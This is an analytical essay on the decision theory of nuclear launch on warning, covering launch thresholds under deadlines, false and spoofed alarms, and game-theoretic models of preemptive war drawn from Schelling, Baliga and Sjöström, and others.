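Deciding when to stop gathering evidence and act is called an optimal stopping problem. The statistician Abraham Wald solved a basic version in the 1940s. *Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a financial adviser who watches an asset's price go up and down before recommending whether to buy or sell. After each movement, the adviser works out how much more likely the movements so far would be if the asset were rising overall than if it were falling. The adviser recommends buying if this ratio passes an upper limit, recommends selling if it drops below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps watching. Wald showed that this rule reaches a given accuracy with the fewest observations on average.

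Wald's limits stay fixed throughout, but a missile alarm has a deadline, and only one of the two choices is irreversible. The closest mathematical match is in Zhang, Moustakides and Poor (2016). *Opportunistic Detection Rules* studies an observer with a limited number of observations, who may stop early only to declare that something is wrong and otherwise must wait until the last observation to decide. At that point the best threshold depends only on the prior odds and the losses from the two errors, as the launch threshold does. Zhang and colleagues found the earlier thresholds by working backwards, comparing the loss from acting now with the expected loss from looking once more.

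The radar example requires working back only one step. Before the report arrives, a leader should launch only if the probability would stay above 83% even after a negative report. A negative report divides the odds by 99, so the odds beforehand must be at least 5 × 99, or 495 to 1. The threshold is therefore 99.8% before the radar report and 83% once no more evidence can arrive in time. With G at 10, the two thresholds are 99.99% and 99%.

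This assumes that the leader loses nothing by waiting for the radar report. If the attack is real and G is 200, a leader who misses the deadline for ordering a launch by one minute might lose about a fifth of the silo force, a loss of 40. The next table shows how a late report affects the threshold and what the report is worth to the leader who starts at 91%.

| Arrival of the radar report | Threshold for launching before it arrives | Value of the report at 91% |
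|---|---|---|
| By the deadline | 99.8% | 88 |
| One minute late | 96% | 52 |
| Two minutes late | 92% | 16 |
| Three minutes late | 89% | 0 |
| Five minutes late | 83% | 0 |

The leader at 91% should therefore wait up to about two minutes past the deadline for the report, accepting the loss of some missiles, but should launch at once if the report would arrive three minutes past it. Losses grow gradually after the deadline, although leaders and their briefers may act as if everything would be lost at once.

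The best thresholds can rise or fall over time. In one of Zhang and colleagues' numerical examples, an error is only twice as bad as the delay from one more observation, and the best thresholds start low and rise. When an error is 20 times as bad as that delay, they start high and fall. A mistaken launch is one of the more serious errors, so the threshold should start very high.

An uncertain deadline is more realistic, because a president cannot know exactly when warheads will land or when communications will fail. Frazier and Yu proved in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that, for many kinds of uncertain deadline, the evidence needed for a decision should decline steadily as time passes. Their decision-maker must choose between two answers and is penalized for running out of time. A president who runs out of time has in effect chosen to ride out the attack, with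 a loss of G if it is real and no loss if it is not. The proof therefore does not apply exactly, but the reason for the decline still does, since each passing minute leaves less time for useful evidence to arrive.

Malhotra and colleagues found another reason for thresholds to fall, even without a deadline. If some cases offer no usable evidence, a long time without a clear answer suggests that this is one of them, so there is less point in continuing to look. Their decision-maker faces many cases in a row, and time spent on one is taken from the next. A president has no next case, and so has much less reason to settle for weak evidence when the sensor data are unclear.

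### The option to launch

Economists hold that the chance to delay an irreversible act has value in itself, called option value. For example, a person who holds an option to buy shares at a fixed price can watch the market before deciding. Using the option early gives up the chance to learn more, so it makes sense only if waiting has some drawback.

In *Grab It Before It's Gone*, Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2025) study when to take a reward that may turn out to be good or bad and may disappear at any time. Their example is a company interviewing a job candidate whom other employers may be about to hire. They show that the problem is equivalent to an American option, which the holder can use at any moment before it expires. They also show that the company gains nothing by rejecting the candidate early, because it can always let the chance lapse.

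A president therefore does not need to decide against launching, only to hold off until the silo missiles are destroyed or the alarm proves false. In Campbell and colleagues' model, good candidates also disappear sooner than weak ones. A missile alarm is an extreme case, because the silo missiles are in danger only if the attack is real. If the alarm is false, the option to launch them never expires. The president learns that the alarm was false when the predicted time of impact passes without an explosion.

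An analyst lower down the chain faces a similar choice between warning now and waiting for the next signal. Blum and Paté-Cornell built their Bayesian model of crises for this choice. At each step, the analyst weighs the burden of an alert against the harm of warning too late for leaders to respond. The model assumes that the crisis will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. This assumption is reasonable for an alert, which mostly requires some preparation, but it would be disastrous for a launch.

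### If waiting costs almost nothing

By Montoya and Kemp's figures, G is close to zero for the United States. They add that launching early cannot reduce American casualties but can cause them if the alarm is false.

If G is zero, the threshold is 100%, and no warning system can provide certainty. Even if G is 1, a president needs odds of 1,000 to 1, and two independent sensors that agree in a crisis give only 990 to 1. On these numbers, ride-out is always the better choice in practice, and the option to launch on warning only adds a risk of accidents.

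The main reply is that G includes the command system as well as the missiles. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, points out that if an attack kills the president before he or she has acted, getting a usable order from a successor will be very difficult. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, regards failing to answer a real attack as a disaster on a par with launching at a false one. A small chance of this outcome can dominate the calculation. Suppose waiting costs 1 if the command system survives and 500 if it collapses, and there is a 20% chance of collapse. Then G is

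0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 500 = 101

and the threshold falls from 99.9% to 91%.

In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), Ford, a former American nonproliferation diplomat, also doubted that a president could count on riding out an attack. He wanted missile defences and stronger command and communications to make ride-out a credible option, "arguably for the first time in decades". But missile defences also make waiting riskier for the opponent.

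The reply shows that G is not zero, but it supports launching on warning only if the risk of collapse is substantial, a country can't reduce that risk in other ways, and retaliation by whatever forces remain is very valuable. The first two conditions depend on engineering and money.

G could also be negative for some real launches. As Montoya and Kemp note, sensors can't detect whether a missile's warhead is armed, and a launch could be an accident. On 10 January 1984, a computer fault produced a message that an American Minuteman missile was entering its launch sequence, and security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied that there had been a real risk. If such a fault launched a Russian missile, American satellites and radars would correctly confirm the launch.

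Answering a single accidental missile, or a limited strike, with hundreds of warheads would turn a catastrophe into a much larger one. Suppose one in five real launches is of this kind, and a full response makes the outcome worse by 700. If G is 200 for the others, its average is

0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 700 = 20

and the threshold rises from 83% to 98%. The number of missiles on the screen would help to tell the cases apart, but Winnefeld warns that an attacker's intentions may become clear only gradually, if at all.

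### What retaliation is worth after deterrence fails

All of these values for G assume that more retaliation is better than less. This is far from obvious, because the purpose of a nuclear threat is to prevent an attack, and the threat has already failed once warheads are on their way.

Retaliation might still limit the damage by destroying weapons that the attacker had kept in reserve, but the attacker would probably fire or move them before the missiles arrived. If the aim is instead to end the war on tolerable terms, or to prevent the attacker from dictating terms afterwards, a country needs weapons it can still threaten to use. Launching its silo missiles at once leaves it with fewer, so waiting may be an advantage. However much a leader values retaliation as punishment, delay makes little difference to it, because the country's submarines can punish an attacker an hour later.

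The strongest argument for a large G concerns deterrence before an attack. A threat deters only if the opponent expects the leader to carry it out, so a leader whose opponent knows they would consider retaliation pointless cannot credibly threaten it. It may therefore make sense to commit to retaliation in advance, even if it would do no good once the attack came.

If the argument is about commitment, though, the policy should be evaluated as a whole, including the false alarms it will face. Ford distinguishes "Type A" risks, of deliberate nuclear use, from "Type B" risks, of accidents. Launch on warning may reduce the yearly chance of a deliberate attack, but it adds some yearly chance of a mistaken launch. Phillips points out that the results of a nuclear war would be the same whether it began by accident or by intention. If so, the policy is worthwhile only if it prevents more deliberate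 attacks than it causes mistaken wars.

The reduction in deliberate attacks is probably small for a country with submarines at sea. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models an attacker who weighs a gain if there is no retaliation against a loss if there is. The attacker goes ahead only if the probability of retaliation is below

gain / (gain + loss)

An attacker who would gain 100 if there were no retaliation and lose 1,000 if there were is deterred when the chance of retaliation is above about 9%. A country with a 70% chance of retaliating after riding out an attack already deters this attacker, so raising the chance to 95% by launching on warning adds nothing. The increase could matter against an attacker with far more to gain or far less to lose, which may include a leader who thinks war is coming anyway.

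A country can also commit just as firmly to retaliating only after impact, when a false alarm cannot trigger it. The case for launching on warning therefore still depends on the chance that nobody would be able to retaliate afterwards. If that chance is small, the value of retaliation hardly affects the choice, because the country can retaliate either way.

### Whose losses count

So far C and G have measured losses to the country that receives the warning. Launching on a false alarm would also kill millions of people in a country that had not attacked. If counting their deaths doubles C to 2,000, the threshold rises from 83% to 91% when G is 200, and from 99% to 99.5% when G is 10. Counting deaths in the other country also lowers G, because additional retaliation kills more people, most of whom had no part in the decision to attack. If those deaths outweigh whatever the retaliation achieves,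 G is negative, and no probability of attack, however high, justifies launching.

Some people hold that killing civilians in retaliation is wrong however the costs and benefits compare. This objection applies equally to a strike ordered after impact. But a leader who is unsure whether retaliation is right can keep thinking after riding out an attack, and cannot take back a launch. Moral doubt therefore adds to the value of waiting, as doubt about the sensors does.

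A president's duty to the people who elected him or her is a reason to give foreign deaths less weight, but hardly to give them none. A leader might also answer that a threat which prevents a war protects everyone, but that argument depends on how the attacks it prevents compare with the mistaken launches it risks.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

The formula requires a probability, and a president would not have a reliable one. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* raises this problem for the American warning system. There is little evidence for estimating the probabilities, so they may be "fuzzy", and it is unclear how a prudent decision-maker should account for that when the stakes are so high.

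Doubt about how reliable the sensors are does not cancel out when a leader estimates the probability of an attack. Suppose a leader in a crisis thinks the sensors are equally likely to give a false alarm one time in a thousand or one time in a hundred. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the first rate makes an attack 91% probable after an alarm and the second makes it 50%. The leader's overall estimate should be about 65%, closer to the more sceptical figure than the 70% midpoint is, because the alarm is itself a sign that the sensors may be the unreliable kind.

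Greater doubt also makes further evidence more valuable. With G at 200, the radar report is worth 88 to a leader who is 91% sure and 124 to one who is 65% sure.

A leader can't resolve every uncertainty in a few minutes, but can check whether the decision would be the same under all the plausible numbers. That check is a better guide than a precise estimate that nobody has good reason to believe. In this example, with probabilities of 50%, 65% and 91% and G values of 10 and 200, launching without the radar is the better choice only if the sensors are the reliable kind and the missiles are vulnerable.

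Having several people judge an alert might also help. Aambø studied a hypothetical coalition of four countries that jointly owned weapons and voted on retaliation. Leaving the decision to one member performed worst, and a simple majority usually gave the best balance between answering real attacks and ignoring false ones. If each member votes to retaliate after 90% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms, requiring three of the four votes leads to retaliation after 95% of real attacks and 0.4% of false alarms.

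The American president decides alone, which is the arrangement that came last in this comparison. But the gain from voting depends on members making independent mistakes, which Aambø concedes is highly unlikely in practice. Advisers whose displays are fed by the same computer would tend to make the same mistake at the same time. A vote would also take minutes, which are worth most to a leader with vulnerable missiles.

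### Warnings that an opponent can fake or jam

The calculations so far have treated false alarms as accidents. Winnefeld raises the possibility that a malicious actor could generate one, perhaps by a cyber attack. A competent forger would try to fool every sensor at once, so agreement among sensors would be weaker evidence of a real attack. Suppose that in a crisis without an attack there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone produces a convincing fake. The likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000, however many sensors agree. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the probability of a real attack is at most 91%. A leader who must be 99% sure before launching could never rely on the sensors alone, however good they were, while a leader with a threshold of 83% would launch in response to a convincing fake.

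The opponent who would suffer the launch has little reason to fake an attack. A third party that wants the two countries to fight is a more plausible culprit, and neither country may be considering that possibility. An essay in War on the Rocks also raises concerns about automated and machine-learning systems, because of their technical limitations and the biases of the people who use them. It argues that the president should not have to decide while it is uncertain whether a warning is genuine.

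Jamming removes evidence instead of adding it. If an attacker blinds the radar in the earlier example, the leader has to decide with the probability of a real attack at 91%. A leader with vulnerable missiles launches, which is the outcome a disarming attacker most wants to avoid. A leader with survivable forces waits. Jamming therefore helps an attacker mainly against a country that loses little by waiting, so the attacker gains little from it.

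Lost contact is also ambiguous, because equipment can fail without an attack. Phillips describes the night of 24 November 1961, when every line between Strategic Air Command's headquarters and NORAD went dead, cutting the headquarters off from the three early-warning radar sites. Either an enemy had attacked or several supposedly independent routes had failed together. Officers told bomber crews to start their engines but not to take off, and then radioed a B-52 flying near the radar in Greenland. Its crew contacted the site and reported no attack. All the routes turned out to run through one relay station in Colorado, where a small fire had cut them.

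The radio call served the same purpose as the radar report in the illustration. It was quick and easy, and it did not go through the equipment that had failed. The precaution taken alongside it may have been less safe than it looked. A former maintenance technician told Phillips that one base in New York first received a coded order to take off and bomb its targets, and that a correction arrived before any aircraft had left. If the technician's memory is right, even a reversible step carried some risk of starting a war by mistake, and it should have required stronger evidence of an attack than if its only drawback were running the engines.

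An attacker who knows the launch threshold can also plan around it. *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game (2022)* shows this for computer networks. A defender receives alerts caused by intruders and by noise, and acts when the number reaches a threshold. An intruder who knows the threshold and can see the number of alerts does best to stay until the alerts reach the threshold and then leave. A nuclear attacker could open with a few missiles that a careful officer would dismiss as a false alarm, as Petrov did with a warning in 1983, and hope to paralyse the command system before the evidence became convincing.

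Any threshold based on sensors is open to this kind of planning, however carefully a government sets it. A rule to wait for a nuclear explosion is much harder to manipulate, because an opponent cannot fake the explosion with a computer and gains nothing by making the warning look doubtful. But an attack that destroys the command system in its first minutes could defeat such a rule, and a government that fears one may consider acting before any warning arrives.

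## How fear of being struck first can cause a war

If a government might strike before any warning arrives, its opponent has a reason to strike even earlier, and fear alone may then start a war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper, Schelling (1958) examined whether this could happen to two countries that both preferred peace. He reprinted the paper as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

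Schelling's example was a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him go. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling suspected that a temptation to strike first, too small to cause a war by itself, might grow as each side took account of the other's fears. He called this growth a "multiplier" effect and looked for it in models where both sides reason correctly.

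### A game with two stable outcomes

In the simplest version of the problem, two countries each choose to strike or wait without seeing the other's choice. The losses here are illustrative. If both wait, neither loses anything. If only one strikes, the other loses 100 and retaliates with its surviving weapons, so the attacker loses 60. If both strike at once, each loses 80.

Let q be the chance that the other country strikes. The expected results are:

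wait: −100q

strike: −60 × (1 − q) − 80q = −60 − 20q

Striking is worse than waiting by 60 if the opponent would have waited, and better by 20 if the opponent strikes. Striking is therefore the better choice only if q, the chance that the opponent strikes, is more than 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%. This formula has the same form as the launch threshold, with q in place of the chance that an alarm is real.

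If more accurate missiles or better defences against retaliation made a first strike more effective, a side might lose 30 by striking first and 70 in a simultaneous exchange.

| | Strike first | Both strike | Be struck first | Striking pays if the other's chance of striking is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original losses | −60 | −80 | −100 | 75% |
| More effective first strike | −30 | −70 | −100 | 50% |

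The first-strike advantage has grown from 40 to 70, so a smaller doubt about whether the other country will strike can now cause a war. Peace is still possible because both countries do best if neither strikes. The political scientist Robert Powell later worked out conditions under which a first-strike advantage does not lead to war.

With either set of losses, the game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Both countries wait if each expects the other to wait, and both strike if each expects the other to strike, even though both would prefer peace. The losses alone do not determine which outcome occurs.

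Game theorists often use a criterion called risk dominance to choose between equilibria. In a symmetrical game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the one that is better for a country that thinks the other is equally likely to strike or wait. With the original losses, such a country loses 50 on average by waiting and 70 by striking, so peace is risk-dominant. With the more effective first strike, both average losses are 50, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. If the loss from striking first were only 20, mutual attack would be risk-dominant, even though peace would still be better for both countries.

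### Where the multiplier does not appear

Schelling began by assuming that each side had some chance of attacking even when it should not, through irrationality, accident or a misjudgement of its interests. He also assumed both sides knew these chances exactly. In his example, peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0.

If each side has a 20% chance of attacking when it should not, a plan to wait is worth 0.64 and an attack 0.4, so both plan to wait. If the chance is 80%, a plan to wait is worth 0.04 and an attack 0.1, so both attack. Fear of being attacked adds nothing to the original chance of attack until that chance passes 50%, when attack becomes certain.

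There is no multiplier because both sides know the basic chances of an irrational attack. Those chances may be high enough on their own to make one side strike. If they are too low, both sides know that, and neither has to worry about what the other fears. Schelling got the same result when he let the two sides take turns.

Suppose, in the model, that side A has a 60% chance of attacking irrationally. Side B then does better by attacking first, and A, expecting this, attacks as well. Oddly, both sides would be better off if B were visibly unable to achieve surprise, because B would then have no reason to attack. Schelling compared this with two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

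This result is somewhat reassuring about small risks, since a 1% chance of a mad or mistaken attack should not lead two sensible leaders into war. But it holds only if they agree on the size of the risk and know that they agree.

### Where it does

The householder may act from fear instead of calculating. If fear makes him more likely to pull the trigger, the burglar sees his nervousness and becomes more nervous himself, and the risk rises on both sides. Schelling found his multiplier in this case, but only because he had dropped the assumption that people choose the better option. A committee of rational members can behave in the same way. Members disagree about how much danger justifies an attack, so greater danger wins more votes for attacking, and chance absences can decide a close vote.

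Schelling found a more important case in warning systems. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but produces more false alarms, and he assumed that some false alarms would lead to a launch. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely has good reason to make its system more sensitive, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake even though it has not decided to attack. The opponent sees the greater danger and makes its own system more sensitive, which increases the danger to the first government.

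Suppose each country has a 2% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis if it sees no danger of attack from the other. For every percentage point of danger it sees, it relaxes its criteria for launching enough to add half a point to its own chance. The 2% on one side adds 1 point on the other, which adds half a point back on the first, and so on until each country's chance settles at 4%. If each adds 0.9 points instead of half a point, the chance settles at 20%. If each adds more than a full point, the chance keeps rising until it reaches certainty or one government stops adjusting.

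Schelling's equations have the same property. The process settles if the product of the two countries' reactions is less than one. Schelling also noted an opposite effect, in which a country that watches more closely is harder to surprise, so its opponent gains less from a mistaken attack and can become more careful.

Even when the process settles, both sides end up with systems that are too sensitive for their common good. Each considers its own risk of being surprised and ignores the danger its false alarms create for the other. Schelling showed that if both have the same chance of attacking deliberately, and a successful surprise attack is still worse than peace, the best equal arrangement is for neither to have a warning system. He did not expect governments to agree on this. Much of a system's sensitivity depends on rules about how long officers wait to be sure, which an opponent cannot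 inspect.

This part of the paper is the closest to launch on warning, but it leaves out decision time. Schelling treated false alarms as a fixed chance for the whole period and explicitly ignored their timing, so the governments in his model cannot wait ten minutes for a radar report before responding to an alarm. He also assumed that a launch on a false alarm would be as effective as a planned surprise attack, which is doubtful. A second independent sensor would weaken his multiplier, because it would reduce false alarms without missing many more attacks.

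### Launch on warning in the two-country game

Suppose both countries in the game adopt launch on warning, and each has an 80% chance of launching its missiles before an attack lands. If the country under attack launches in time, the result is close to a simultaneous exchange. On average, a country that strikes first now loses 76 instead of 60, and the country it attacks loses 84 instead of 100.

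0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 80 = 76

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 = 84

Striking now is better than waiting only if the other side's chance of striking is above 76 / (76 + 4), or 95%. This puts numbers on an argument Harold Brown made in 1970. The argument also applies to the defender, which has less reason to strike early if it can launch in time.

Launch on warning also creates a risk of mistaken launches. If each country has a 1% chance of launching on a false alarm during a crisis, the expected loss to each is about 1.6, even if neither government wants to strike. Without the policy, the loss would be zero as long as neither thought the other's chance of striking was above 75%. The policy is therefore worth its risk only if it prevents mutual preemption that would otherwise break out in more than about one such crisis in 50.

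Because missiles can be launched by mistake, each side faces at least a 1% chance of being struck during the crisis, however peaceful the opponent's leaders are. With a threshold of 95%, this risk alone would not lead either side to strike first, but it becomes dangerous if an alert on one side increases fear on the other, or if leaders do not know each other's motives.

### How one country's alert frightens the other

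A country preparing to attack would start its bomber engines and send up its airborne command posts, as American officers did after a doubtful warning in June 1980. Suppose two countries, A and B, each put the odds that the other is planning an attack at 1 to 1,000, and each thinks an alert is five times as likely from an opponent planning an attack as from one that is not.

1. A's warning system gives a false alarm. A puts its bombers on alert, and officers soon find the error.
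2. B detects the alert but not the alarm behind it. B's odds rise to 1 to 200, and it alerts its own forces.
3. A sees B's alert. It has just dismissed its own alarm, but B now seems to be getting ready, so A's odds also rise to 1 to 200. A keeps its bombers on alert and sends more submarines to sea.
4. B takes this as further preparation, and its odds rise to 1 to 40. It responds, and A's odds rise to 1 to 40 as well.
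5. After another round, both countries put the odds at 1 to 8.

Now another false alarm occurs in either country. If an alarm from that sensor is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as when there is none, it raises the leader's odds of an attack from 1:8 to 125:1, a probability above 99%. At the original odds of 1:1,000, the same alarm would have raised the probability to only 50%. Neither country learned anything about the other's intentions while the odds rose from 1:1,000 to 1:8.

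Each leader wrongly treated the other's alert as independent evidence of a planned attack. An alert that B orders because it has seen A's is almost as likely whether or not B is planning an attack, so it should barely change A's estimate of the risk. To correct the error, A has to know that B saw its alert and accept that the alert looked threatening, which is hard for officers who know their own precautions were defensive.

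But A's fear, which began with a misreading, is now partly justified, because B has become more likely to believe a false alarm of its own and launch by mistake.

The outbreak of the First World War is the usual historical example, though its armies took days to mobilise. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, recount how Germany's war plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia had fully mobilised. Russia mobilised in July 1914 and assured Berlin that this was not directed at Germany. Germany attacked France anyway, because its plan left no time to find out whether the assurance was true. Historians disagree about how much fear explains. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany was seeking territory and commercial power. If he was right, Russia's mobilisation gave the German government an occasion for a war it was willing to fight.

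### A peaceful act that looks hostile

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) includes a model that is closer than Schelling's to the situation of a leader reading a warning screen. One country either acts peacefully or attacks. A second country receives a report of that action and then chooses its own. An attack is always reported correctly, but a peaceful act has a fixed chance of being reported as an attack. Either country may be a "bad" type that always attacks, while a normal country prefers peace if it expects peace.

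Suppose the second country thinks there is a 2% chance that the first is bad, and that a peaceful act looks hostile 1% of the time. If it receives a hostile report, the probability that the first country really has attacked is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 67%

With the original losses of 60, 80 and 100, the second country should hold back, because 67% is below the 75% threshold. The more effective first strike lowers the threshold to 50%, so the country should attack. The larger first-strike advantage therefore makes the same false report lead to war.

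In this model, the second country in effect has a warning system that never misses an attack, so the first country cannot achieve surprise and gains nothing by trying. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that this makes peace easier to sustain than when both countries act at once, as long as misreadings are rare (below 20% with the original losses). But if mistrust is high enough that the second country answers every hostile report with an attack, peace still fails whenever a peaceful act looks hostile.

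They also studied repeated encounters of this kind. If both countries can see that one has misread the other, two normal countries eventually learn each other's character and settle into peace. If only the country that made the error sees the mistaken report, the other cannot tell why it has turned hostile, and conflict can become permanent. The lesson for alerts is that a government should tell its opponent when a false alarm has made it raise its readiness.

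In their model, the second country must decide what to do after one report and cannot look for better evidence, whereas officers in 1979 and 1980 used the minutes they had to compare the warnings with other data. A leader can also hold back after a hostile report and retaliate later, but the model reduces this option to a single loss.

### When leaders do not know each other's motives

In his first model, Schelling assumed that both sides knew the chance of an irrational attack. Baliga and Sjöström instead gave each leader private information, so that each knows how bad he or she would find an attack but not how bad the opponent would find it. They called the result the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that a few people who enjoy conquest force everyone else to be aggressive in self-defence.

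In their model, a leader who attacks suffers a personal loss, which is equally likely to be any value from zero to some maximum. A leader who attacks a peaceful opponent also gains a little, say 10. A leader who stays peaceful and is attacked loses 100. Leaders whose personal loss from attacking is below 10 will always attack, because the gain outweighs it. Other leaders would prefer peace if they could be sure their opponent would stay peaceful.

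Fear spreads from the leaders who always attack. A leader with a cost of 12 gains nothing by attacking a peaceful opponent, but the small chance of facing one who always attacks is enough to make that leader attack too. A leader with a cost of 20 then has to worry about both the leaders who always attack and those who attack out of fear, and so on for leaders with higher costs. How far the fear spreads depends on how many leaders find war very costly.

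| Highest possible cost of attacking | Leaders who would always attack | Leaders who attack once fear has spread |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 150 | 6.7% | 17% |
| 110 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 95 | 10.5% | 100% |

In the last row, every leader finds attacking less bad than being attacked, so the decision to attack spreads to all of them, including the roughly nine in ten who would prefer peace. Schelling's multiplier can therefore arise even when leaders calculate correctly, as long as they are uncertain about each other and some of them are close to indifferent.

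Baliga and Sjöström's model has no false alarms, but they are easy to add. In the row with a maximum of 150, suppose that each leader who chooses peace has a 5% chance of launching by mistake. If leaders did not react, each side's chance of attacking would rise from 17% to 21%. Because they do react, it rises to 26%. The mistakes themselves account for about four points of the increase, and more than five points come from leaders who attack because they fear the other side's mistakes.

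Mistaken launches can start this process even when nobody wants war. Without the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, no leader in the row with a maximum of 95 has any reason to start a war, and peace is possible. Adding a 1% chance of a mistaken launch on each side makes peace impossible. The few leaders who would lose almost nothing by attacking strike to avoid a mistake by the other side, others then fear them, and eventually all attack.

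The result depends heavily on those few leaders. If every leader would lose at least 40 by attacking, a 1% chance of a mistaken launch would not lead any of them to attack, and peace could hold as long as the chance was below 40%. A country that attacked an opponent with submarines at sea would lose far more than zero, so the more alarming version of the result probably does not describe two large nuclear powers on an ordinary day. It is more plausible for a leader who believes that war is coming anyway and compares a first strike with a worse war, because the additional loss from striking may then seem close to zero.

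Leaders can sometimes stop fear from spreading by talking, even though anyone can lie. In Baliga and Sjöström's analysis, the two leaders each first send a friendly or a tough message. The most peaceful leaders send the friendly message, and so do the most aggressive, who hope to catch a trusting opponent off guard. Moderately fearful leaders send the tough message because it lets them predict what will happen. Two tough messages lead to peace, and a mixed pair leads to war. Since the moderately fearful leaders don't send friendly messages, fear can't spread through them from the aggressive to the peaceful. If aggressive leaders are very rare, the chance of peace can be close to 100%.

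Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War* that a leader can also show peaceful intentions by not mobilising. In their model, a country that has not mobilised cannot attack. Some leaders who have much to lose from war accept the risk of not mobilising if aggressive opponents are rare enough. But if both countries mobilise, each takes the other's mobilisation as a sign of hostility and attacks, although both may have wanted only to be safe.

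These remedies take more time than a missile alarm allows. An exchange of messages could calm a crisis that lasts for days, but a leader with seven minutes to decide is unlikely to reach the opponent, let alone judge the reply. Baliga and Sjöström mention in a note that a faulty early-warning system could cause a country to fire in the mistaken belief that a war has begun, but they leave such accidents out of their model. Leaders in the model decide whether to attack based on their beliefs about the opponent's motives, without any sensor data on what the opponent has done.

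### More weapons can harm peace before they help

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) separates two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what a country gains by attacking an opponent who would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive motive is what it saves by attacking an opponent who is going to attack. In the two-country game with the original losses, the predatory motive is −60, meaning a country loses by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the preemptive motive is 20.

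In the model, two countries repeatedly choose between peace and attack until one attacks. If both know exactly how much peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last as long as neither country gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. A country's losses if it is attacked are irrelevant because nobody attacks in a peaceful equilibrium. In this case, more weapons on both sides always make peace easier to sustain, because they make war worse for the attacker.

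Chassang and Padro i Miquel then introduced slight doubt. Each country gets its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace and does not know the other's. A country whose estimate is just high enough to justify peace has to consider that the other's may be just too low. Even when the errors become vanishingly small, peace between equal countries survives only if the two motives add up to less than zero, which is the same test as risk dominance. The original losses meet this condition, since −60 + 20 = −40. With the more effective first strike, the sum is −30 + 30 = 0, which is exactly on the border.

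Weapons can now harm peace. They reduce the predatory motive by making a first strike worse for the attacker, but they may also increase the preemptive motive by making it much worse to be struck first. In the next table, war becomes worse for everyone with each row, but in the middle row it becomes especially bad for a country that is struck first.

| Weapons on each side | Strike first | Both strike | Be struck first | Sum of the two motives | Does peace survive a little doubt? |
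|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | −30 | −35 | −40 | −25 | Yes |
| More | −40 | −60 | −110 | +10 | No |
| Very many | −190 | −195 | −200 | −185 | Yes |

When both countries have very many weapons, war destroys both whoever starts it, so striking first saves almost nothing. Chassang and Padro i Miquel contrasted "guns", which may encourage preemption, with "nukes", which deter it. Their conclusion about nuclear weapons assumes that both countries face ruin whoever strikes first. An arsenal that can destroy silos and command posts but leaves the attacker some hope of limiting the retaliation has the properties of the middle row. Crisis stability depends on how much a country loses by striking second, and that loss can grow while the number of warheads stays the same.

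They also found that unequal strength can help keep the peace. An overwhelmingly stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side would lose whether it struck early or late. The weaker side must still be able to hurt the stronger one enough to deter a planned attack. This result probably applies less well to nuclear weapons, because a weaker country with a few vulnerable missiles may have to fire early to do any damage.

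The uncertainty in this model is about the value of peace, not about whether an attack is under way. Neither country can receive a false alarm, launch by mistake or wait for a second report. The model is relevant to launch on warning mainly because it shows that even a tiny doubt about what the other government thinks can matter. Adding false alarms would presumably make peace harder to sustain, because each country would have something else to doubt.

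### When fear makes a country cautious

Fear of an opponent can make a country less aggressive. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but a driver who becomes convinced that the other will not swerve is better off swerving. Suppose two countries are contesting a territory. A country that pushes forward alone gains 10, one that gives way loses 20, and each loses 100 if both push and war follows. If neither pushes, neither gains or loses anything. Pushing is then the better choice only if the other country's chance of pushing is below 10 / 90, or about 11%, so a country that grows more afraid that its opponent will push has less reason to push itself.

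Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, worked out when a conflict takes each form. In their model, two countries share a territory, and each can leave the division alone or make an irrevocable demand for more. If both make demands, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede or fight, and the country that moved first may have a better chance of winning a fight. Neither knows how heavy a burden making a demand would be for the other.

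They found that fear makes countries more aggressive when the losses from war are fairly small, the advantage of moving first is large, and countries care more about keeping what they have than about gaining the same amount. A country that expects a challenge then wants to avoid being caught unprepared. When the losses from war are very large, or moving first brings no military advantage, fear makes countries more cautious, because conceding is better than fighting.

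However, if war would do little damage, making it somewhat more damaging increases the chance of conflict, because each country expects the other to give up more to avoid fighting and so has more to gain from making a demand. Beyond a certain point, the opponent is already willing to concede everything, and further increases in damage only discourage demands. Baliga and Sjöström see this in the Cold War. During the Berlin crisis, Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that the city was not worth a war to the United States. Asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, he said it was not, but that the Americans were the ones who would have to cross a frontier.

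Nuclear war is about as destructive as war can be, so this model seems to imply that fear should make nuclear powers careful. But it assumes that a country that does not challenge can always avoid war by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that the result could reverse if countries feared surprise attacks that led automatically to war. The destructiveness of war, combined with a large advantage from moving first, could then make each side more aggressive.

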